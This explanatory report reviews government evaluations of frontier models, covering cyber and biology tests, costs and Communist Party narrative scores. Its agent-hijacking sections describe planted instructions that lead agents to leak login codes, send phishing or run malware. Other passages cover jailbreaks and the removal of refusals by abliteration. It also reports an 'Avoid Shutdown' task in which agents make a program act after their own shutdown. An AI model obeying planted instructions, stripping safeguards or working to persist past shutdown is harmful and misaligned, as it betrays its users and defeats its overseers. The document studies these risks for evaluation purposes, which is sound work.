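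OpenAI's own tests also show little sign of a jump in cyber ability. With 12 attempts at each task, o1 solved 13% of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 16% for o1-preview, and OpenAI rated o1's cyber risk low. The 13% is far below the 45% on Cybench, which also consists of professional-level tasks, partly because OpenAI kept only tasks that required a chain of at least two exploitation steps and that nobody could solve by copying a textbook example.

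### Biology

US AISI again used five question sets from LAB-Bench, and o1 did about as well as the best reference models. It appeared weaker than the human experts on four sets and similar to them on the fifth, which tests reading tables. Bioinformatics software clearly helped o1 with questions about DNA and protein sequences, bringing it close to the experts, but made only a marginal difference on questions about cloning. But when US AISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. Repeating a question is easy, so the single-answer score understates what a user could achieve with the same method.

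US AISI also tried open-ended questions, as it had recommended in November. It removed the answer options from 200 of the sequence questions, 40 from each of five types. Scores generally fell for both o1 and the reference models. This supports the suspicion that models had sometimes found the right option by elimination, but part of the fall comes from strict marking. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. With a list of options, a model that calculates 380 will pick 379 and get the mark.

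US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that, without better question sets and laboratory studies, US AISI remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real risk. UK AISI withheld its biology findings, as it had in November. The only published judgement about biological weapons therefore came from OpenAI, which rated the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as medium because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It said o1 did not enable non-experts to create one, since that takes hands-on laboratory skill. US AISI's tests measured general research skills, so they can neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's assessment.

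### Software and AI development

On MLAgentBench, where agents try to improve machine-learning models, o1 averaged 48%, about level with both o1-preview and the October Sonnet. When US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts, o1 reached 81%, o1-preview 78% and the October Sonnet 73%, but these differences are also within the margin of error. The technical report describes nine tasks, but its results table omits one, predicting house prices, and the published averages match the other eight.

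UK AISI's software engineering tasks produced the widest gap in the exercise, with o1 scoring 50% and the October Sonnet 67%. One family of tasks, "Bugged Tools", accounts for about 7 of the 17 points. In these tasks, the agent has to work with software tools that may be faulty and notice when they are. Here o1 succeeded 24% of the time, the October Sonnet 72% and o1-preview 73%. The drop from o1-preview to o1 suggests a problem with how this version of o1 handled tools, rather than a loss of programming ability.

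The "Avoid Shutdown" task family, which UK AISI had not listed in November, is more relevant to loss of control than anything in the first report. The agent must arrange for a program to write a particular value to a file after the agent has been shut down, while an adversary may try to stop the program. The October Sonnet succeeded in 21% of attempts, o1 in 11% and o1-preview in 2%. The agents were following instructions, so these scores too measure their ability to do this, not their inclination.

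o1 averaged 12% on the three families that would take an expert an hour or more. These results were soon outdated. By late 2025, AISI reported that the best models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time.

### How far the tool-calling faults limit the findings

The early version of o1 often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and a badly formatted command could fail even when the idea behind it was sound. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so staff made further repairs and ran the full set again. Both institutes still warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests.

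METR had the same difficulty with an earlier version of o1. According to OpenAI, o1 did worse than an existing public model when METR used a simple agent. METR then tailored the agent, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, and o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the simple agent, and about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

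A tool-calling error can make o1 fail a task but can't produce a correct flag, so the three additional cryptography tasks it solved are sound evidence of ability. The low software score is much weaker evidence that o1 lacks ability. With ten attempts per task, its average on the British software families rises from 50% to 87%, compared with 93% for the October Sonnet. One would expect such a rise if many of the failures were accidents that a retry could fix. NIST's phrase "on par" is best read as a minimum estimate of o1's ability.

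### The agencies that helped

NIST credited four other American agencies with helping to test o1, whereas the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet credited none. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, helped with the cyber tests, as did the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Experts from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, helped with the biology tests.

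For the cyber evaluation, experts from the NSA, CISA and US AISI read transcripts of o1 and the reference models attempting the Cybench tasks. They commented on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses meant for real operations. Their opinions could have helped to show how far Cybench scores carry over to real attacks, but US AISI and UK AISI published none of them. The scores in the report come from automated marking.

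The biology experts' contribution is unknown. NIST wrote only that they had "assisted", and the technical report does not mention either agency. The experts might have checked questions, advised on what to test, or reviewed transcripts as the cyber experts did.

All four agencies were represented on a new body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by US AISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on 20 November 2024, the day after the first joint report. Its members were to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and run joint red-teaming exercises. Given the timing, the help with o1 could plausibly have come through this body, but neither the o1 report nor its summary mentions the Taskforce. Its remit was much wider than the report's three domains and included nuclear and radiological security,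 chemical security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, according to NIST, more than ten agencies were taking part.

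## DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025: security, censorship and cost

CAISI published the next American report on frontier models, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, on 30 September 2025, nine months after the one on o1. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The DeepSeek models were open-weight and already public. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the report the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

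The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Only gpt-oss is open-weight. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, 13 of them on performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. The domains had changed considerably since the o1 report. Cyber and software engineering remained, and safeguards returned as jailbreaking tests, but biology no longer had its own capability tests. Agent hijacking, political narratives, cost and adoption were new.

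### Performance, cost and adoption

In December 2025 CAISI published a short evaluation of a second Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. It listed the new model's scores beside those of the earlier models, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
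| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

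CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in cyber and software engineering. This is a demanding comparison for V3.1 because the best American model could differ from one benchmark to the next. V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro. It beat Opus 4 on both mathematics sets and gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 and still behind the leading American models on agentic cyber and software tasks.

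CAISI also compared what customers pay for a given level of performance. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes at length or needs many attempts. CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, attributed the difference to retries, tool calls and the extra passes that V3.1 needed on long jobs.

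This result holds for customers who pay for a hosted service. A news item on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC pointed out that CAISI had used the prices of the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), while anyone can install DeepSeek's models on their own machines. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* likewise described the ability to run and adapt a model outside its developer's service as one of the main attractions of open weights. Costs would be quite different for a company with idle hardware or a customer of a cheaper hosting firm.

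CAISI measured adoption mainly by counting downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. According to Ticong, V3.1 also received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face were 10% of R1's at the same age and less than 5% of gpt-oss's.

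Cost and adoption are not risk domains, but adoption matters for estimating harm because a security flaw can do more damage in a widely used model. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a single copy can serve one hobbyist or a million customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

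### Agent hijacking

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, to make the agent work for the attacker instead of the user. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave. CAISI has described the risk as growing because agents increasingly handle emails, websites and code from outside sources.

The American institute had been working on such tests since before its change of name. Its code, described in U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, adapts AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich, to run on the testing framework Inspect. A test of this kind has five steps:

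1. The tester builds a simulated environment with tools such as an email account, a calendar and a file store, all filled with invented data.
2. The agent gets an innocent job that requires it to read some of the data, for example summarising the day's messages.
3. The tester plants an instruction in one of those messages, perhaps to send the user's login details to an outside address.
4. The agent runs, and the software records every action it takes.
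5. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The share of runs in which it did is the attack success rate.

In CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login credentials, all in simulation. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models. Ticong reported one of the underlying results, in which R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

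A ratio of 12 could mean rates of 1% and 12% or of 8% and 96%, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email. If the figure is the ratio of two average success rates, the American rate can't have been above about 8%, because the DeepSeek rate would then exceed 100%. The result on login codes suggests that the DeepSeek rates were also high in absolute terms. DeepSeek's weaker general ability probably doesn't explain the gap. An agent has to be fairly competent to carry out an attacker's instructions, so weaker ability would tend to lower the attack success rate.

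"US frontier models" meant GPT-5 and Opus 4 in this comparison, so the "12 times" figure compares DeepSeek's open-weight models with the best closed ones. CAISI reported separately on gpt-oss, the closest American equivalent of DeepSeek's models, and found that it matched or exceeded the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, which is a much weaker claim than "12 times".

The result also depends on the choice of attack, because a model trained to resist a well-known attack may still fall for a new one. In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent built on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. CAISI concluded that testers should adapt their attacks to each model, as real attackers would. For its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it picked the most effective attack for each model on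 a separate set of scenarios before scoring the model. DeepSeek's high rate is thus good evidence of a real weakness, but a low rate against a fixed set of attacks would be only weak evidence that a model is secure.

### Jailbreaking

For the jailbreak comparison CAISI took requests that were overtly malicious, in areas including harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime, and put them to each model using a common jailbreaking technique. It then counted the share of requests to which the model responded. R1-0528 responded to 94% and the American reference models to 8%. (Ticong gave ranges of 95–100% and 5–12% for phishing, malware and other restricted requests, which can't be the same averages.)

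The comparison is not quite equal, because Opus 4 and GPT-5 are available only through their developers' services, where a developer can add filters around the model, while downloaded weights have only the defences trained into them. The fairest control is again gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, and it did much better than DeepSeek here. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models helped with a majority of the malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak, while the American models, both closed and open-weight, did not. This means external filters can't account for the whole gap.

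Weak defences were not unique to Chinese models, however. Less than a year earlier, UK AISI had easily bypassed the safeguards of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though with a different attack and different requests. The gap CAISI measured in 2025 may largely reflect how much work each developer had since put into its defences.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report acknowledged that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a skilled attacker does not need a jailbreak. The 94% figure is therefore more informative for a company that wants to offer a DeepSeek-based chatbot to the public and would have to build its own defences against misuse by customers.

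### How CAISI measured Communist Party narratives

The political test starts from a set of questions on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). CAISI attached flags to the questions for particular party narratives, or talking points, that it considered inaccurate or misleading. Grading consists of comparing the model's answer with the flagged narratives and recording which of them it agrees with. In the Kimi evaluation, CAISI defined the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points that the model aligns with when asked a question from the set. For *N* questions, this can be written as

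score = (100/*N*) × Σ (*aᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

where *nᵢ* is the number of narratives flagged for question *i* and *aᵢ* is the number that the answer repeats or endorses. Suppose there are two questions, one with four flagged narratives and one with two. A model that repeats one of the four and neither of the two scores 25% on the first question and zero on the second, or 12.5% overall.

CAISI's main finding was that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models. Ticong reported rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, so even in Chinese V3.1 did not repeat the great majority of the talking points. The American models have no duty to the Chinese state, so their 2–3% is roughly the level to expect from ordinary errors by models and graders, or from narratives that are common in the material all models learn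 from. V3.1's English score is only two or three points above that level, and its Chinese score is a clearer sign of political influence.

CAISI called this a censorship evaluation and labelled higher scores "more censored", but a score based on repeated narratives captures only one kind of censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would presumably score zero under the published definition, because it has repeated no talking point.

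*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests 19 models' willingness to help with political content, suggests that much of the censorship consists of refusing to help. The benchmark includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that Taiwan is in practice an independent nation. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model, complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving the China-critical ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the drop was 55 percentage points. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the China-critical claims than with the harmless ones.

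The version of a model tested also matters. Ticong reported that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, which suggests that any bias it found was in the model itself. This applies only to the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because nobody outside the developers can run the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes an additional control in DeepSeek's official app: filters on the company's servers monitor questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply about Taiwan or Tiananmen. A user of the app could therefore meet more censorship than CAISI measured.

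People who use DeepSeek's models through another company's service might encounter less censorship. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models and measured how far their answers differed from those of a baseline group of models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly, but those of the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The baseline models were mostly Western, and the results might have been different with Chinese ones. CAISI's reference models were likewise all American, but CAISI also flagged particular narratives, which is a more definite standard than distance from the average.

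### Kimi K2 Thinking and the change of scale

On the political test, Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Its result in Chinese is about the same as that of R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

Kimi's 26% and the 12% that V3.1 scored in Chinese do not show that Kimi is twice as censored. CAISI warned against direct comparisons of this kind because it had expanded both the questions and the narrative flags since September. Either change can alter the score of an unchanged model. New questions may cover more sensitive subjects and raise the average, while new flags change the denominator. In the example above, if CAISI flagged four more narratives for the first question and the model's answer repeated none of them, the same answer would score 12.5% instead of 25%.

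Comparisons within the December test remain sound. CAISI reran R1 and R1-0528 on the expanded set, along with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It used the same questions and flags to find that Kimi and R1-0528 behaved alike in Chinese and to measure the gap between Kimi's answers in Chinese and in English. The December comparison did not include V3.1, so these reports don't establish whether Kimi is more or less censored than V3.1.

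The gap between languages is large enough to affect policy. A purchasing office that tested Kimi only in English would find it close to the American models on censorship and miss how differently it answers Chinese-speaking users. The gap also makes it harder to attribute Kimi's answers to a fixed "opinion" in the model, since the same weights give different accounts of the same events depending on the language of the question. One plausible cause is that Chinese-language training text contains more of the official account. Another is that developers concentrate their political training on the language the Chinese authorities are most likely to check. CAISI's scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

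### One government's narratives and political bias in general

CAISI's measure is a fairly good test of whether a model repeats the CCP's positions. But a model that scored zero would not necessarily be politically neutral, since it could still favour one American party, the Russian government or any view that CAISI had not flagged. A model that is cautious about all politics could score high or low depending on whether the test counts refusals.

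*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs each of 32 prompts on subjects sensitive for the CCP with a Western prompt of the same structure, to separate Chinese political censorship from general caution. Tiananmen is paired with the shootings at Kent State University, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. A model that refuses both prompts probably avoids atrocities in general, but if it refuses only the Chinese one, political control is the more likely cause. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese version but not the Western one. This design could also detect an American model that protected the reputation of the United States, which CAISI's design cannot do.

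Ozerov (2026) defined bias more broadly in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions in several languages, and counted an answer as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, portrayed the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sided with government authority on a question of values. He summarised the results as "it's complicated". The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations, among others. This approach picks up slanted opinions as well as false claims, but whether an answer is too favourable to a government is a matter of judgement, and the scale openly takes a Western liberal position as its reference point. CAISI counted only inaccurate and misleading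 narratives, which is narrower and easier to defend, provided that one trusts its list.

Chinese influence can also appear in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports that Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question was about. When asked about ethnic minorities in other countries, for example, some models recited China's official position and left out the country in question. Questions only about China's own controversies would miss this.

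None of CAISI's published model reports focuses on political bias in an American model. The DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations include American models for comparison, but CAISI's political bias questions to them covered only the CCP's narratives.

The US government also has a policy on political bias in American models. On 23 July 2025, the same day as the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological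 dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order enforces this through contracts. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), its specifications or evaluation results. If the government ends a contract because of non-compliance, the supplier must pay the decommissioning costs. The order does not require CAISI to test models for neutrality. NIST has announced an agreement on evaluating AI between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the federal government's main buying agency, but so far this has not produced a public neutrality score for any American model.

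CAISI could not simply reuse its existing measure to test models against the order, because the second principle concerns what a developer intended, while the alignment score measures only what a model writes. A test for the order would also need questions on subjects that divide Americans, and someone in the government would have to decide which answers count as dogma. That is more awkward for an agency under the president than flagging the claims of a foreign ruling party, and this may partly explain why no comparable test exists.

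### Criticisms of the DeepSeek report

The most detailed published attack came from Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report a political "hit piece" and accused NIST of using fear to protect American companies. Some of his specific objections are stronger than this general one.

Hartford complained that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's models, and predicted that such a comparison would have shown that the problem lay with open models in general, not DeepSeek in particular. But gpt-oss, also an open model, resisted the common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek did. Hartford considered gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak, and it may well be with a different technique. Still, a single model from one of the richest American developers can't represent all open models, so his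 prediction remains untested for the rest. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that xAI's Grok was also missing from the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, in the week of the report.

Hartford also objected to CAISI's private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. The objection is fair, although secrecy guards against contamination, as with UK AISI's private cyber tasks in 2024. The case for secrecy is weaker for the political measure than for cyber, because readers need to see a narrative to judge whether it is "misleading", while they can check a captured flag without sharing the examiner's politics. Publishing even a sample of the questions, flags and graded answers would let Chinese and other critics argue about particular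 cases.

Hartford wrote that CAISI provided no methodology for its cost comparison and that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token". CAISI's claim was about the cost of reaching a similar level of performance, not the price of a token. CAISI also documented at least part of its accounting. It later referred readers to an appendix of the DeepSeek report for the definition of "weighted tokens", the unit in which it sets agents' budgets.

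Hartford's central charge was that NIST blurred three situations: using DeepSeek's own app or API, which sends data to China; using the model through another hosting company; and running the weights on one's own computer, which sends data to nobody. He stressed that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in the weights. CAISI runs the weights itself, which answers part of this criticism because the security results then concern the model and not the company's servers. In the methods appendix to its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI explained that it downloads Chinese open-weight models to its own cloud servers and does not query their developers' APIs. It added that it might have obtained different results through the APIs, especially on security and safeguards. Hartford's claim that local weights transmit nothing is true of a model that only produces text, but an agent with an email account can send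 a password to a stranger even when it runs on the user's own computer, as the hijacking tests showed.

Politicians applied the findings to questions that CAISI had not tested. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI concluded only that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. The only foreign models it had tested were three from DeepSeek, so its evidence did not extend to foreign AI as a class. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped that the report would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. That bill targets DeepSeek's own app, and the main worry about the app is that it sends users' data to China, which CAISI could not examine by running the model weights on its own servers.

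## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026: capability gaps and safeguards

CAISI tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest open-weight model, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). The results cover five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and the cost of using the model. They do not cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking, Communist Party narratives or adoption, all of which CAISI had examined in DeepSeek's earlier models seven months before.

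Of the five domains, only cyber is clearly an area of possible harm. In the software tasks, models fix bugs or rewrite a program in another programming language, whereas the 2024 tests also included improving machine-learning models. The science questions range from olympiad problems to graduate-level research and don't focus on dangerous topics. The main purpose seems to have been to measure how far China's best model trailed the American ones.

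### DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The disagreement comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA's science questions, one point below Opus 4.6, and slightly beat it on all three mathematics sets. But V4 Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on three other benchmarks: 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning; 44% to 78% on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs; and 32% to 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

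PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used are not public, so DeepSeek had little or no chance to train on them or tune its model to them. That could explain part of the drop, though the tasks may also require skills that V4 Pro lacks. A faulty set-up is a less likely cause, at least for question answering, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its chart of the disagreement shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, where V4 Pro is roughly level with the American models, and benchmarks from CAISI's set where it lags behind them. The eight-month estimate is a fairer summary than either half of the chart because it uses CAISI's whole set.

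In 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026, it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither significantly weaker on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it excludes the cost of failed attempts. Still, a result this favourable to a Chinese company is some evidence against Eric Hartford's charge that CAISI's reports serve to protect American companies.

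### How CAISI turns scores into months

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. A student's marks depend both on the student's ability and on how hard the questions are, and the method estimates the two together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

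*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

*θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then scaled ability so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and Opus 4.6 scored 999, a gap that means Opus 4.6 has almost exactly three times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro has a 25% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 3), Opus 4.6 should solve it about half the time (odds of 1 to 1).

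GPT-5 reached V4 Pro's level about eight months before V4 Pro did. When CAISI plotted each country's best models over time, the American models tended to lead the Chinese ones by roughly the same amount.

This method can compare models that have not all attempted the same tasks. It can also estimate results for tasks a model did not attempt. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the method to estimate the rest of its 32% score. Since that was the only cyber benchmark in the main results, the report's one cyber figure for V4 Pro is partly a statistical estimate.

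The formula also assumes that a more capable model has better odds on every task, by the same factor. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 don't fit this well, because V4 Pro was slightly ahead in mathematics and well behind in abstract reasoning and cyber. A single number averages over these differences, so it depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI weighted them equally, so of the nine benchmarks in the main results, the one in abstract reasoning counts as much as the three in mathematics combined. The published margin of error of 28 points either way doesn't cover the choice of weights. Someone who cared mainly about cyber would weight the domains differently and might well get a different number of months.

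### GLM-5.2: capability

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. The assessment covers overall capability, cyber, agent security and safeguards, making it the broadest American report since the 2025 report on DeepSeek.

The table gives the scores, in per cent, for every benchmark outside mathematics.

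| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
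| GPQA (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in cyber.

The 15 benchmarks behind the July estimate do not include ARC-AGI-2, so abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, no longer counted. GLM-5.2 might have come out further behind on the benchmarks used in May, so the change from eight months to six does not show that the overall gap has shrunk since V4 Pro.

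The mathematics results hardly affect the comparison, because all five models scored at least 95% on all three sets. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. It found that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the five models on any set.

As with DeepSeek, the developer rated its model more highly than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark Z.ai could not have seen.

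### Agent security

CAISI evaluated agent hijacking again in this report, using a private test called HijackEval that plants instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, and none ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks and adapting them to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the instructions, with five runs, so CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Even so, Chinese open-weight models evidently need not have poor agent security. The result is a marked change from 2025, when DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times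 as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

### Safeguards: cyber and biology

CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, on subjects such as developing exploits, sabotage and evading defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which CAISI picked separately for each model. When GLM-5.2 did respond under a jailbreak, its answers tended to contain fewer relevant details than without one.

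GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working exploits, and counted how many messages it produced before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks have no openly malicious framing, so an attacker who leaves out their motive can get help that GLM-5.2 would refuse if they stated it. The refusal rate on the 30 requests is therefore weak evidence of how well GLM-5.2's safeguards would hold up against a careful attacker. But refusing all such work would also shut out security researchers, who build exploits to show that a flaw is serious.

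Before 2026, biology last had its own tests in the report on o1, where US AISI measured the model's capabilities. In 2026, CAISI tested refusals instead, asking the models a private set of sensitive biological questions and recording whether they answered and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks again often made its answers less detailed.

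CAISI stated that this benchmark assesses compliance and detail, "not accuracy", so a model that gave confident, detailed and wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones. By contrast, the 2024 reports measured biological skill but published little about whether a model would use it for harm. GLM-5.2's score on FrontierScience, which includes biology, was within nine points of the best American model's. The model is therefore unlikely to lack the relevant knowledge entirely, but solving olympiad problems is very different from working with pathogens. Judging the risk would require either an uplift study or data on the accuracy of GLM-5.2's answers to the sensitive questions, and CAISI published neither.

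These refusal rates apply only to the unmodified GLM-5.2. Anyone who hosts the model can remove the refusals, for example by abliteration, which edits them out of the weights. CAISI therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's next model at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

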